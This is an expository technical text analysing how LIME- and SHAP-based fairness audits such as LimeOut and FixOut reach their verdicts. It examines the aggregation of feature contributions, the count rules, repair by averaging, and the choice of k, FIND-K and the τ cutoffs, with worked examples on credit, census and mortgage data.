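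Contributions for sex also cancel out. About two thirds of the people in the census data are men, so if sex had an effect of the same size on everyone, but with opposite signs for men and women, the sum over a representative sample would be only a third of the absolute total. LimeOut still ranks sex fourth for the random forest and sixth for logistic regression, and cancellation makes such high ranks more striking, if anything. The greater danger is that a balanced sample could push sex out of the top ten, so that the audit misses a classifier's reliance on it.

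#### Which class LIME explains

So far, every coefficient has described the probability of approval. An audit could instead explain whichever class the classifier predicted for each person. A refused woman's coefficient for sex would then be positive, because it would describe the probability of refusal. If the classifier approved all 70 men and refused all 30 women, the total would be +20 instead of +8. If it approved everyone, the total would stay at +8. Under this convention, the signed total depends on the decisions as well as on the sample.

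Software may also explain different classes in different parts of the same study. For the German data, Alves and colleagues report an average SHAP contribution for sex of −6.84 with random sampling and +6.85 with submodular pick, each using 10 percent of the data. The two values are almost identical in size but have opposite signs, which suggests that the two procedures explained opposite classes.

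Absolute values avoid these problems, but they lose the direction of the effect and prevent noise from canceling out. Suppose the classifier ignores a feature and its LIME coefficients are random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The signed average approaches zero as the auditor explains more predictions, while the mean absolute value stays near 0.008. This matters little for the top few places but could decide which feature ranks tenth.

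### Frequent features and strong features

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a feature to rank higher if it appears in more explanations, so their importance score adds up the absolute values of its coefficients without dividing by the number of appearances. Van der Linden and colleagues doubted that this works for text, because a word like "the" has little effect on any prediction but appears so often that its small coefficients could add up to a high score.

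They also questioned whether coefficients from different explanations can be compared. A coefficient's size depends partly on how many features the explanation includes and on the prediction being explained, so 0.10 might be the largest coefficient in one person's explanation and the smallest in another's.

Their test removed words and measured the effect on the classifier. They deleted the highest-ranked word from each document, then the two highest-ranked, and so on, following the global ranking. Let $x_i^k$ be document $i$ without its $k$ highest-ranked words, and let $f$ be the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. For up to $K$ deletions, their measure is

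$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \operatorname*{avg}_{i}\big[f(x_i^0) - f(x_i^k)\big].$$

Deleting the first few words in a good ranking should cause a large drop in probability. The baseline is the average of five runs that delete words at random.

One classifier sorted 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews into positive and negative, with an accuracy of 0.85. The other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with an accuracy of about 0.75. On both tasks, LIME's importance score did only slightly better than random deletion, and no better for the first few deletions. The LIME rankings of the top ten words for each topic included common words and punctuation marks.

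Average importance did much better. So did a second proposal, which lowers a word's score if its influence is spread over many classes. For each word $j$, it calculates LIME's score separately for the documents in each class, converts these scores to shares $p_{cj}$, and measures their spread with the entropy $H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$. The final score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right)\sqrt{\sum_i \lvert w_{ij}\rvert},$$

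where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. This did better than average importance on the newsgroup posts and slightly worse on the reviews.

These results do not carry over directly to an audit of a lender. Most words are absent from most documents, which gives common words an advantage. Every applicant has an income and a sex, so common features have no such advantage if the explanations include every feature. The advantage returns if LIME keeps only 10 of 14 features. The entropy weighting could do real harm in an audit. If sex affects approved and refused applicants equally, its entropy is the maximum for two classes and its score is zero.

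Average importance has a different weakness, in that it can rank a feature highly based on only a few explanations. If sex appears in only 2 of 500 explanations, with a coefficient of 0.30 in both, it outranks income with a coefficient of 0.20 in all 500. That ranking could alert the auditor to a serious problem affecting a few people, or it could reflect noise in two explanations. Bhargava and colleagues cite the 2019 study as a possible source of a better aggregation method but did not try one.

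NormLIME addresses the comparability problem by weighting each coefficient by its share of the explanation's total absolute coefficients. A coefficient of 0.10 counts in full if it is the only one in the explanation, but only a tenth as much if the absolute coefficients add up to 1.

Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They showed people images of the pixels that each method ranked as important for a digit and asked which image best distinguished that digit from the other nine. In 83 completed surveys, NormLIME received 939 votes, LIME received 438, and two other methods received 283 combined. However, people may prefer an image that looks like the digit even if the network uses something else.

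A second test deleted the lowest-ranked pixels and retrained the network. Deleting half the pixels according to the NormLIME or SHAP ranking did not reduce accuracy. When 60 percent or more were deleted, SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME. Because the network was retrained, this test measures how useful the pixels are for the task rather than how much the original network relied on them.

In their comparison with LIME, Ahern and colleagues also define LIME's score as the square root of the sum of *squared* coefficients, which is not the formula that Ribeiro and colleagues published. Squaring gives more weight to a few large coefficients. For example, four coefficients of 0.20 outrank one of 0.60 under the published formula, because they add up to 0.80, but the single coefficient ranks higher under the squared version, with a score of 0.60 against 0.40.

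### Effects that averages hide

Ranking features by their mean absolute value undervalues those that are decisive for only a few people. Okeson and colleagues came to this problem through interviews with ten machine learning developers in the summer of 2020. All ten used such rankings somewhere in their work, though some knew of the problem.

The researchers compared this ranking with three others. One used the full range of a feature's SHAP values, and another used the "typical range", from the 5th to the 95th percentile, to exclude outliers. The third counted how often a feature was among the three most influential for a prediction. On the census data, capital losses rose from eighth by mean absolute value to second by range because of a few people with extreme losses. Capital gains had a higher mean absolute value than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43) but were in the top three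 for only 20 percent of people, compared with 34 percent for working hours.

Seven of the ten developers then returned for a second interview. Each looked at a model with the usual ranking and said what it had learned, how they would explain it to a non-expert and how they would start debugging it. They then answered the same questions using all four rankings. Five used disagreements between the rankings to decide what to investigate. One found a group of patients in a health survey with implausibly low blood pressure readings, probably errors or missing values. The developers also became less certain of their first answers, as the researchers had hoped. They worried about how long the comparison would take.

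This was a small study of experienced users. Everyone saw the single ranking first, so some of the new doubts may have come from spending longer with the model. The study also did not test whether the developers' revised answers were more accurate. It does show that people who rely on one ranking can change their minds when they see another.

In an audit, the hidden effect might be discrimination against a small group. Suppose 5 percent of a lender's applicants are self-employed, and women make up half of both the self-employed applicants and the rest. The classifier lowers the approval probability of self-employed women by 0.40 but does not use sex for anyone else.

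Even if every explanation were exact, a coefficient for sex that was 0.40 in size for the self-employed and 0 for everyone else would have a mean absolute value of only 0.02. If ten other features each contributed 0.03 to every prediction, sex would rank eleventh by this measure. Its typical range would be 0, because only 2.5 percent of applicants are at each extreme. Its full range would be 0.80, which would rank it first.

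LIME's explanations would be inexact, though. Most of the altered records for a self-employed woman describe people who are not self-employed, and the default kernel barely reduces their weight. With 14 features and a large sample, the coefficient for sex would be about 0.021 in size for self-employed applicants and 0.019 for everyone else, while the true effects are 0.40 and 0. No summary of these coefficients, including the range, would show the auditor a problem with how the classifier treats self-employed women.

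SHAP would preserve more of the difference. If it samples the omitted features independently from the same population, sex would have an absolute SHAP value of 0.105 for the self-employed and 0.005 for others. The mean absolute value would still be only 0.01, but the range would be noticeable.

Submodular pick does not protect against this either. Once the set contains one explanation that includes sex, another explanation adds no coverage by including it, even if its coefficient for sex is ten times as large.

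An auditor can look at the group separately, but only if she thinks to check it. Van der Linden et al. and Ahern et al. both define versions of their scores for a single predicted class, and the same approach works for a group of people. With LIME, the auditor has to explain only self-employed applicants and also supply a table of example records containing only self-employed people, because otherwise the altered records would still come from the whole population. Every altered record would then describe a self-employed person, and the coefficient for sex would be 0.40 in size.

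## From a ranking to a verdict in LimeOut and FixOut

An auditor needs a rule for deciding from a global ranking whether a classifier is unfair. LimeOut and FixOut, both from the same research group in Nancy, France, count the sensitive attributes near the top of the ranking. Between 2020 and 2021, the group changed how many sensitive attributes must appear there for a classifier to be called unfair.

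### The procedure

The audit takes five inputs: a trained classifier $M$, a dataset $D$, a list $S$ of sensitive attributes, an explainer $E$ and the number $k$. LimeOut always uses LIME as $E$. The audit also needs a count rule $c$, the number of sensitive attributes at which a classifier is judged unfair. The papers treat $c$ as part of the procedure rather than as a setting.

1. Choose a sample of people from $D$ and use $E$ to explain $M$'s prediction for each of them.
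2. Combine the contributions into one score per feature. Let $L$ be the $k$ features with the largest scores, ignoring sign.
3. Find $S' = S \cap L$, the sensitive attributes in the top $k$.
4. If $|S'| \geq c$, call $M$ unfair and repair it. Otherwise, call $M$ fair and leave it alone.

The last two steps ignore the size of the contributions. A sensitive attribute in tenth place counts as much as one in first place, even if its contribution is close to zero. A verdict of "fair" means only that fewer than $c$ sensitive attributes are in the top $k$.

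### The five datasets

Bhargava and colleagues tested LimeOut on the first two datasets below. In November 2020, Alves and colleagues added the other three.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | People | Features | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (the US census data) | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | 32,561 | 14 | Marital status, race, sex |
| German credit | Whether an applicant is a good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 20 | Sex, telephone, foreign worker |
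| HMDA (US mortgages) | Whether a loan is high-priced | 92,793 | 28 | Sex, race, ethnicity |
| LSAC (US law students) | Whether a student passes the bar exam | 26,551 | 11 | Race, sex; later also family income |
| Default (Taiwanese credit cards) | Whether a cardholder defaults | 30,000 | 23 | Sex, marital status |

The sex column in the German data also records marital status, with values such as "single male", so the audit cannot separate the two. The mortgage data includes the applicant's age, but age is not on its list of sensitive attributes. For the Taiwanese data, Alves and colleagues name two sensitive attributes in their text but count three in their summary table.

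### The verdict on a census model

Bhargava and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 80 percent of the Adult data. This type of model turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Most people in the data earn less than $50,000, so the researchers added synthetic high earners to the training set to balance the two classes. They also tuned the probability threshold for predicting high income. The model was right 82.65 percent of the time on the remaining data.

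The first column of features below is LimeOut's ranking for this model. The second is its ranking after the repair.

| Rank | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital gains (−23.79) | Capital gains (−23.54) |
| 2 | Capital losses (−6.47) | Capital losses (−5.77) |
| 3 | Weekly hours (−2.50) | Education, as a number (−1.67) |
| 4 | **Marital status (2.12)** | Weekly hours (−1.54) |
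| 5 | **Race (1.93)** | Country (0.80) |
| 6 | **Sex (1.80)** | Education, as a category (0.55) |
| 7 | Education, as a number (−1.57) | **Sex (0.48)** |
| 8 | Age (0.70) | Type of employer (0.43) |
| 9 | Education, as a category (0.67) | Age (−0.24) |
| 10 | Relationship (0.24) | Relationship (0.07) |

All three sensitive attributes are in the original model's top ten, so Bhargava and colleagues call the model unfair. Three attributes are enough for that verdict under every version of the count rule.

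### One attribute or two

Bhargava and colleagues call a classifier unfair if "sensitive features" rank in the top ten, but they don't say how many. Their random forest for German credit had one sensitive attribute in its top ten. They took no action, even though dropping that attribute would have made the model more accurate, so in practice they required two.

The group later lowered the requirement to one. FixOut's *Tutorial 1* (2021) audits a German credit classifier built by bagging, which combines models trained on random resamples of the data. The text gives the sample size as 500 explanations, but the code sets it to 100. Foreign worker is the only sensitive attribute in the top ten, in seventh place with a contribution of 0.007. The largest contribution, from other debtors, is −0.047. The tutorial calls the model unfair, though it would have counted as fair under the group's published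 rule of four months earlier.

| Version | Sensitive attributes required | Verdict on the tutorial's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LimeOut, June 2020 | Two, in practice | Fair |
| LimeOut, November 2020 | Two | Fair |
| FixOut, December 2020 | Two | Fair |
| FixOut talk and tutorial, April 2021 | One | Unfair |
| FixOut, August 2021 | One | Unfair |

The slides for the talk, *Making ML fairer through explanations, feature dropout, and aggregation* (Alves, Bernier and colleagues, 2021), mix the two rules. The audit slide requires at least one sensitive attribute, while the repair slide still assumes more than one. The August paper, by Alves and colleagues, gives no reason for the change.

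Requiring two sensitive attributes on the list can make the verdict depend on the weaker one. In the November 2020 ranking of a bagging classifier for law students, race was second, with a contribution of −3.94, and sex was tenth, with −0.07. The model counted as unfair only because sex was on the list as well as race.

Adding an attribute to the sensitive list can have the same effect. In the first FixOut paper, Alves and colleagues added family income to the list for law students. When they ranked the features of a bagging classifier with SHAP, sex and family income were in the top ten but race was not. With the earlier list of race and sex, the same ranking would have passed.

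The one-attribute rule fits process fairness better, since Bhargava and colleagues define a fair process as one that uses no sensitive features. But a classifier is also much more likely to break this rule by chance. If the 20 German features were ranked at random, at least one of the three sensitive attributes would appear in the top ten 89 percent of the time, and at least two would appear there 50 percent of the time.

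### Repair by averaging

When the audit calls a classifier unfair, LimeOut builds a replacement from several retrained models. If $i$ sensitive attributes are in the top $k$, it trains $i$ models that each omit one of them and another model that omits them all. The replacement averages their probabilities. For person $x$ and class $C$,

$$P_{\text{final}}(x \in C) = \frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{t=1}^{i+1} P_{M_t}(x \in C).$$

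For the Adult logistic regression, this means four models: one without sex, one without race, one without marital status and one without any of the three.

| Model | Accuracy on Adult |
|---|---|
| Original | 82.65% |
| All three sensitive attributes removed | 81.97% |
| Average of the four retrained models | 84.18% |

Bhargava and colleagues report that the gain from averaging is statistically significant. But the gain may not come from dropping sensitive attributes, because averaging several models often improves accuracy by itself. The researchers also tuned the threshold for the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, so a small shift in the threshold could have changed the accuracy.

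The effects were smaller in later experiments. Over ten runs in the November 2020 study, averaging changed the accuracy of the Adult logistic regression by no more than 0.4 percentage points, a difference that Alves and colleagues call negligible. Over 30 runs with FixOut, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which was not significant. In the German tutorial, accuracy rose from 73.3 to 73.7 percent, or one more correct prediction among the 300 people in the test set. These results suggest that averaging usually reduces accuracy little or not at all.

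Deleting every sensitive attribute can reduce accuracy more than averaging does. Bhargava and colleagues found that deletion lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression on the German data from 74.67 to 69 percent, while the averaged model stayed at 74.67 percent.

The way the repair works probably explains the original two-attribute rule. If only one sensitive attribute is in the top ten, the model that omits that attribute is also the model that omits all of them, so there is nothing to average. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that LimeOut "seems of little use" in this case and suggest using the model without that attribute. A limitation of the repair had thus become part of the definition of an unfair classifier. The tutorial avoids the problem by giving the repair function all three attributes on the German list, instead of only the one in the top ten.

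Bhargava and colleagues also write that LimeOut removes features strongly correlated with sensitive ones. But their procedure has no step for finding such features, and "relationship" remains among the top ten features in both repaired Adult models.

### How much dependence remains

Each sensitive attribute in the top $k$ is missing from only two of the $i+1$ retrained models: the one that omits that attribute and the one that omits them all. The other $i-1$ models still use it. If changing attribute $j$ changes the output of model $t$ by $\Delta_t$, then it changes the averaged output by

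$$\Delta_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{\substack{t=1 \\ t \neq j}}^{i} \Delta_t.$$

In the Adult case, two of the four models still use sex. Suppose that changing a person's recorded sex from female to male raises both models' predicted probability of high income by 0.10. The average over all four models then rises by 0.05. The repaired model therefore depends on sex less than either of those two models does, but it still depends on it.

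It therefore fails Bhargava and colleagues' definition of process fairness. The model with all three attributes removed satisfies that definition, and its accuracy is only 0.68 points below the original's. American lenders are not allowed to use sex or race in credit scoring, so they would have to choose that kind of model over the average.

As the audit finds more sensitive attributes, the repair removes each one from a smaller share of the models. A third of the models still use any given attribute when there are two, half when there are three, and three quarters when there are seven.

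In August 2021, Alves and colleagues pointed out this problem themselves when they applied FixOut to text, where the sensitive features are words and may be numerous. They addressed it by dropping words in groups. In one example, eight words form three groups, so the repair needs four models, and two of them use any given word. Without grouping, seven of nine models would use it. They tested grouping on a random forest that detects hate speech, and the contributions of all seven words they tracked were lower with grouping than without it. One word still rose in the ranking, from 20th to 12th.

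The April 2021 slides report average contributions before and after repair for three datasets, four kinds of classifier and three sensitive attributes per dataset. With LIME and simple averaging, the contribution shrank in 33 of the 36 combinations and grew in the other three. It never reached zero. For the random forest on the Adult data, the contribution of race fell to 49 percent of its original value, that of marital status to 57 percent and that of sex to 60 percent, which is close to the values expected from the arithmetic.

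For the bagging classifier on the same data, the contribution of sex rose from 2.11 to 3.03. It also rose when the researchers used SHAP. This may be because a model trained without marital status relies more on sex to compensate. Sampling could also explain the rise, as could positive and negative contributions cancelling out.

#### Weighted averages

The first FixOut paper replaced the simple average with a weighted one. It rescales the contributions in the top $k$ so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If $c'_t$ is the rescaled contribution of the attribute that model $t$ omits, the weights are

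$$w_t = \frac{c'_t}{1 + \sum_{u=1}^{i} c'_u} \quad (t \leq i), \qquad w_{i+1} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{u=1}^{i} c'_u}.$$

The model that omits every sensitive attribute always gets the largest weight or ties for it. Among the other models, those that omit a more important attribute get more weight.

For AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple models, the SHAP ranking on the Adult data had marital status first, at −2.57, and sex eighth, at 0.45. If the rescaling uses absolute values, the model without marital status gets a weight of 0.47, the model without sex gets 0.06 and the model without either gets 0.47. Only the model without sex still uses marital status, so the contribution of marital status should fall to about 6 percent of the original, and it fell to 6 percent. The contribution of sex should fall to about 47 percent, because only the model without marital status still uses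 it, and it fell to 55 percent. The paper does not mention absolute values, but without them marital status, as the most negative feature, would have a rescaled contribution of 0, and the model that omits it would get no weight.

The weighted average nearly eliminates reliance on the strongest sensitive attribute and leaves about half the reliance on a weaker one. Both attributes were still in the repaired model's top ten, so the model would count as unfair in a second audit, even under the two-attribute rule.

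### Checking the repair

Bhargava and colleagues check the repaired model by running LIME on it and comparing its ranking with the original model's. They take smaller contributions from sensitive attributes as evidence of a fairer model, even if the new ranking would not pass the audit. The repaired logistic regression has one sensitive attribute in its top ten, so it passes under the two-attribute rule but fails under the one-attribute rule. The repaired random forest has sex in sixth place and marital status in seventh, so it fails under both.

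Because LIME is used to check both the original classifier and the averaged model, it can miss the same dependence both times. If its wide kernel hides how the classifier treats a small group, such as self-employed women, it will probably also hide how the averaged model treats them. The choice of explainer can also reverse a verdict. When the top ten features were used, all four mortgage classifiers passed with LIME and failed with SHAP.

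The Adult logistic regression gives another reason for caution. LIME fits a linear regression, so each coefficient is a weighted sum of the classifier's outputs. If LIME uses the same altered records and keeps every feature, a feature's coefficient for an averaged model is the average of its coefficients for the separate models. Race had a contribution of 1.93 in the original model, and half of the retrained models still use it. If those models relied on race as much as the original did, its contribution after averaging would be about 0.96, enough for fifth place. But race is not in the repaired model's top ten, so its contribution must be 0.07 or less. By the same reasoning, the contribution of marital status would be about 1.06, but it is also missing from the top ten.

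The retrained models may have relied on these attributes much less than the original did. Or the second ranking may differ for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as which people's predictions LIME explained. The published rankings are not enough to tell which is the case.

A more direct check would change only each person's recorded race and compare the effect on the original and repaired models. This would take only a few queries per person. The LimeOut and FixOut papers instead supplement their rankings with measures of outcome fairness, which don't measure how much a model relies on race.

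### Later use and development

Researchers outside the group have also used LimeOut's rule. *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography* applied it to models that predict divorce, religiosity, first employment and completion of education from Russian survey data. The sensitive attributes included gender and whether a person's first partnership had broken up. The paper repeats the original wording about sensitive features in the top ten, so it also leaves unclear whether one such feature is enough.

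FixOut has moved toward other kinds of tests. In September 2023, the project announced that it had become part of a startup project (FixOut, 2023). It later released a Python package, which reached version 0.1.35 in April 2025. The package's documentation, described as subject to change, still lists explanations and repair among its purposes (FixOut, 2025).

FixOut's documented core functions calculate measures of outcome fairness, such as demographic parity and equal opportunity, and list the features most strongly correlated with each sensitive attribute, but they do not give a verdict based on the top $k$ features. They also train test models that try to predict either a sensitive attribute from the outcome alone or the outcome from sensitive attributes alone. If either kind of model does well, the auditor knows that the outcome and the sensitive attributes are closely related in the data,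 but she still has to test whether her classifier depends on the sensitive attributes.

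## How the number of features considered changes the verdict

Three of the four mortgage classifiers that passed with LIME did so only because the audit stopped at the tenth feature. In their November 2020 study, Alves and colleagues audited all five datasets using the top 10 features (k = 10). After the models for HMDA, the mortgage dataset, passed, the researchers tried k = 15 on that dataset alone. Bagging, AdaBoost and the random forest now failed, and only logistic regression still passed.

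This part of the bagging ranking decided that classifier's verdict:

| Rank | Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Reverse mortgage | −0.659 |
| 8 | Applicant over 62 | 0.532 |
| 9 | **Ethnicity** | −0.409 |
| 10 | Co-applicant over 62 | −0.334 |
| 11 | Property value | −0.327 |
| 12 | **Race** | −0.319 |
| 13 | Applicant's age | −0.305 |

The study used the two-attribute rule, so this classifier passes for any k up to 11 and fails from 12 on. Under the one-attribute rule that the group adopted in 2021, it would have failed at k = 9, so raising k would have been unnecessary.

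Race would have made the top ten if its contribution had been 5 percent larger. Balloon payments (large final installments) also take up two columns in the data, which rank second and fifth. Removing one of them from the ranking would move race up to eleventh.

The verdict also depends on which attributes are listed as sensitive. If the list had included the indicator for applicants over 62, which ranks eighth, the classifier would have failed the two-attribute rule at k = 9, and the usual setting of k = 10 would have been enough to detect the failure.

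Alves and colleagues explain why they changed k, and the change made their audit stricter. But an auditor who sets k after seeing a ranking can often get either verdict. A lender could choose k = 8 for this classifier and pass under both rules. The choice of k would have mattered less with SHAP, since race and sex ranked third and fourth in the SHAP ranking that Alves and colleagues published a month later.

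### The smallest k that fails a classifier

Under the count rule, a classifier fails if at least $c$ sensitive attributes are among its top $k$ features. Let $k^*$ be the rank of the $c$-th sensitive attribute, counting from the top. The classifier fails if $k \geq k^*$ and passes otherwise. For the bagging classifier, $k^*$ is 9 when $c = 1$ and 12 when $c = 2$.

Raising $k$ can add sensitive attributes to the list but never removes any, so it can turn a pass into a failure but not the reverse. At $k = d$ the list contains every feature, so any classifier with at least $c$ sensitive inputs fails, even if none of them affects its predictions.

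Failure can become certain before that point. A list of k features leaves out $d - k$, so at least $s - (d - k)$ sensitive attributes must be on it. The classifier fails whatever the ranking if

$$k \geq d - s + c.$$

The law-student data has 11 features, and from December 2020 onward the group counted three of them as sensitive. With k = 10, only one feature is left out, so the top ten always includes at least two sensitive attributes and every classifier fails under either rule. When Alves and colleagues repeated their audit in 2021, the law-student classifiers failed all 50 times at every sample size, but these failures are not evidence that the classifiers relied on sensitive attributes.

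### How often a random ranking would fail

On the other datasets, failure at k = 10 is not certain, but it may still be likely, as the earlier calculation for randomly ranked German features showed. In general, the probability that a random ranking puts at least $c$ sensitive attributes in the top k is

$$P = \sum_{i=c}^{s} \frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{d-s}{k-i}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

The LimeOut and FixOut papers do not report these probabilities, but the feature counts they give are enough to calculate them. For k = 10:

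| Dataset | Features | Sensitive attributes | At least one in the top ten | At least two in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | 3 | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| German credit | 20 | 3 | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| HMDA | 28 | 3 | 75.1% | 28.4% |
| Default | 23 | 2 | 69.2% | 17.8% |
| LSAC (from December 2020) | 11 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The same k is a much stricter test on Adult than on HMDA, because ten features make up 71 percent of the Adult list but only 36 percent of the HMDA list. Raising k to 15 on HMDA increased the chance of two sensitive attributes appearing in a random list from 28.4 to 55.6 percent, so some new failures were to be expected from that change alone.

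On Adult under the one-attribute rule, a failure proves little, because a ranking that contained no information would fail almost every time. A pass would mean much more, because it would require all three sensitive attributes to be among the last four features. This calculation is for a random ranking, which a fair classifier would not produce. If the classifier ignores sex, an accurate explanation should put sex at or near the bottom.

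Noise can also make part of a ranking random. Suppose a small decision tree uses only five of the 14 Adult features, none of them sensitive. The other nine have true contributions of zero, so sampling noise determines which of them rank sixth to tenth. If the noise affects all nine equally, at least one sensitive attribute reaches the top ten 95.2 percent of the time, and at least two do so 59.5 percent of the time. The tree would therefore usually fail an audit even though it uses no sensitive attributes.

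Under the one-attribute rule, no choice of k keeps the failure rate of a random ranking at or below 5 percent for these datasets. Even at k = 1, a random Adult ranking fails 21 percent of the time, because three of the 14 features are sensitive. Under the two-attribute rule, the largest k that meets the 5 percent limit is 2 for Adult, 3 for German credit and 4 for HMDA, all far below ten.

### FIND-K

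In August 2021, Alves and colleagues proposed an algorithm, FIND-K, that sets k from the contributions themselves. It uses kurtosis, which measures how far a set of numbers owes its spread to a few extreme values. For $n$ contributions $x_i$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the kurtosis is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

FIND-K removes the lowest-ranked feature, recalculates the kurtosis and repeats. It stops when the kurtosis differs from that of the original list by more than a threshold α, and the remaining features are the top k.

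Take a classifier with contributions of 8, 3, 2, 1 and 1:

| Contributions left | Kurtosis | Difference from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2.85 | 0 |
| 8, 3, 2, 1 | 2.16 | 0.69 |
| 8, 3, 2 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 8, 3 | 1.00 | 1.85 |

With α = 0.5, FIND-K stops after the first removal and keeps four features. With α = 1 it keeps three, and with α = 1.5 it keeps two.

The paper says that the list is in descending order, but not whether this order ignores signs. The order needs to ignore them, because an algorithm that sorted the Adult logistic regression's features by signed value would first remove capital gains, the most important feature.

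#### Results for different values of α

Alves and colleagues tried six values of α, with 50 repetitions of each audit, under the one-attribute rule. These are their results for logistic regression with LIME and random sampling:

| α | LSAC: mean k | LSAC: unfair verdicts | Adult: mean k | Adult: unfair verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 47 of 50 | 10.0 | 46 of 50 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 28 of 50 | 10.0 | 46 of 50 |
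| 1.5 | 4.0 | 10 of 50 | 10.0 | 46 of 50 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6 of 50 | 9.9 | 46 of 50 |
| 2.5 | 1.8 | 1 of 50 | 9.9 | 44 of 50 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0 of 50 | 9.8 | 44 of 50 |

α almost completely determines the verdict on the law-student data but hardly matters on Adult, at least for this classifier. For AdaBoost on Adult, however, mean k fell from 10 to 2.2 and the number of unfair verdicts fell from 50 to 2.

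A verdict can also stay the same when k falls sharply, if a sensitive attribute ranks near the top. For a random forest on the law-student data, with LIME and submodular pick, mean k fell from 8.9 to 2.0, but the number of "unfair" verdicts fell only from 50 to 48.

Alves and colleagues recommend an α between 0.5 and 1 for users who don't know what k should be. Moving from one end of that range to the other reduces the unfair verdicts on the law-student logistic regression from 47 to 28. At 28 verdicts, the classifier was called unfair 56 percent of the time, with a mean k of 6.4. A random ranking of the 11 features would be called unfair 93.9 percent of the time with k = 6. The audit called the classifier unfair more often than not, even though its sensitive attributes ranked lower than they would in a random ranking.

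#### Whether α is easier to choose than k

FIND-K replaces an arbitrary k with an arbitrary α. Alves and colleagues argue that one value of α can suit many different rankings, because it lets k adapt as explanations vary from run to run. But k adapts to changes in kurtosis, which don't reliably show where the important features end.

One list of ten feature contributions might contain a single 10 and nine 1s, while another falls evenly from 10 to 1. A sensible cutoff would keep few features from the first list and more from the second, but FIND-K does the opposite. With α = 0.5, it keeps nine features from the first list and two from the second. With α = 1, it keeps eight and one.

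This happens because one outlier in a list of $n$ numbers can push the kurtosis up to about $n - 2$. Each removal then lowers the kurtosis by about 1, so the algorithm soon stops. The kurtosis of an evenly declining list barely changes until only two or three features are left.

Alves and colleagues also have no independent standard for a suitable k. They warn that a badly chosen k could stop FixOut from detecting unfairness, because sensitive attributes might be missing from the list. They don't give similar attention to the opposite error, where the audit fails a classifier that doesn't rely on those attributes. They could have measured this error by running FIND-K on classifiers trained without the sensitive attributes, with those columns left in the data that LIME explains.

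According to the paper, FIND-K starts with all the features, but the reported mean k never exceeds 10, even for the German data, which has 20 features. The search may have started from a list of ten, or the software may have cut the result off at ten. Alves and colleagues remark that FIND-K found an average k of around 10 for the German data at α = 0.5, the same value as in the group's earlier studies. If ten was the maximum, this agreement is not evidence that ten is a good choice.

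The number of features an auditor starts with can reverse the verdict. Suppose she applies FIND-K with α = 0.5 to the published bagging ranking for HMDA. If she starts with the top ten features, FIND-K keeps four, none of them sensitive, and the classifier passes. If she starts with all 15 published features, FIND-K keeps 12, the twelfth of which is race, so the classifier fails under both count rules. The result is the same whether she uses signed contributions or absolute values.

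Alves (2022), in *Hybrid processing for algorithmic fairness*, a doctoral thesis, also includes an evaluation of FIND-K.

### A share of the total contribution

A simpler approach is to keep as many features as it takes to reach a fixed share of the total contribution. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, use this cutoff when they don't know in advance how many features matter. If $W_j$ is the $j$-th largest absolute contribution, the number of features kept is

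$$k_\tau = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} W_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} W_j} \geq \tau\right\}.$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.8. They were studying how consistently LIME and SHAP select features for a single prediction, but a fairness auditor could apply the same formula to a global ranking.

One clear advantage of the cutoff over a fixed k is that it takes account of the size of the contributions. In the published ranking for AdaBoost on the Taiwanese credit card data, marital status is second and sex is tenth, so the classifier fails the two-attribute rule at k = 10. But sex accounts for less than 1 percent of the total contribution. With τ = 0.8, the list stops at seven or eight features, depending on contributions that Alves and colleagues did not publish, so the classifier passes. The cutoff would also help the decision tree that uses five features, because noise in the other nine would add little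 to the total.

But the auditor still has to choose τ, and the verdict can be just as sensitive to τ as to k. For the Adult logistic regression that Bhargava and colleagues audited, a change of five percentage points is enough:

| τ | Features kept | Sensitive attributes among them | One-attribute rule | Two-attribute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | None | Fair | Fair |
| 0.80 | 4 | Marital status | Unfair | Fair |
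| 0.85 | 5 | Marital status, race | Unfair | Unfair |

The four features outside the published top ten contribute too little to alter any of these results.

A classifier could also pass by relying more on another feature. If the contribution of capital gains doubled and the others stayed the same, capital gains and capital losses together would exceed 80 percent of the total. The list would stop at those two features, and the classifier would pass under both rules without relying any less on marital status, race or sex.

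Conti and colleagues also give a condition under which $k_\tau$ stays the same from run to run. Suppose that, for some margin $\delta$, the combined share of the kept features averages at least $\tau + \delta$, and averages $\tau - \delta$ or less without the last of them. If the variances of the kept features' individual shares add up to no more than $\varepsilon\delta^2/2$, then $k_\tau$ is the same with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

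In the Adult example, the first three features account for about 77 percent of the total and the first four for about 82 percent, so δ is at most 0.025. To guarantee the same k nine times out of ten, the combined standard deviation would have to be below about 0.6 percentage points. The bound is conservative, so k could be stable with more variation than that. The proof also assumes that the shares vary independently, which is impossible if they must add up to 1, so the condition is only a rough guide.

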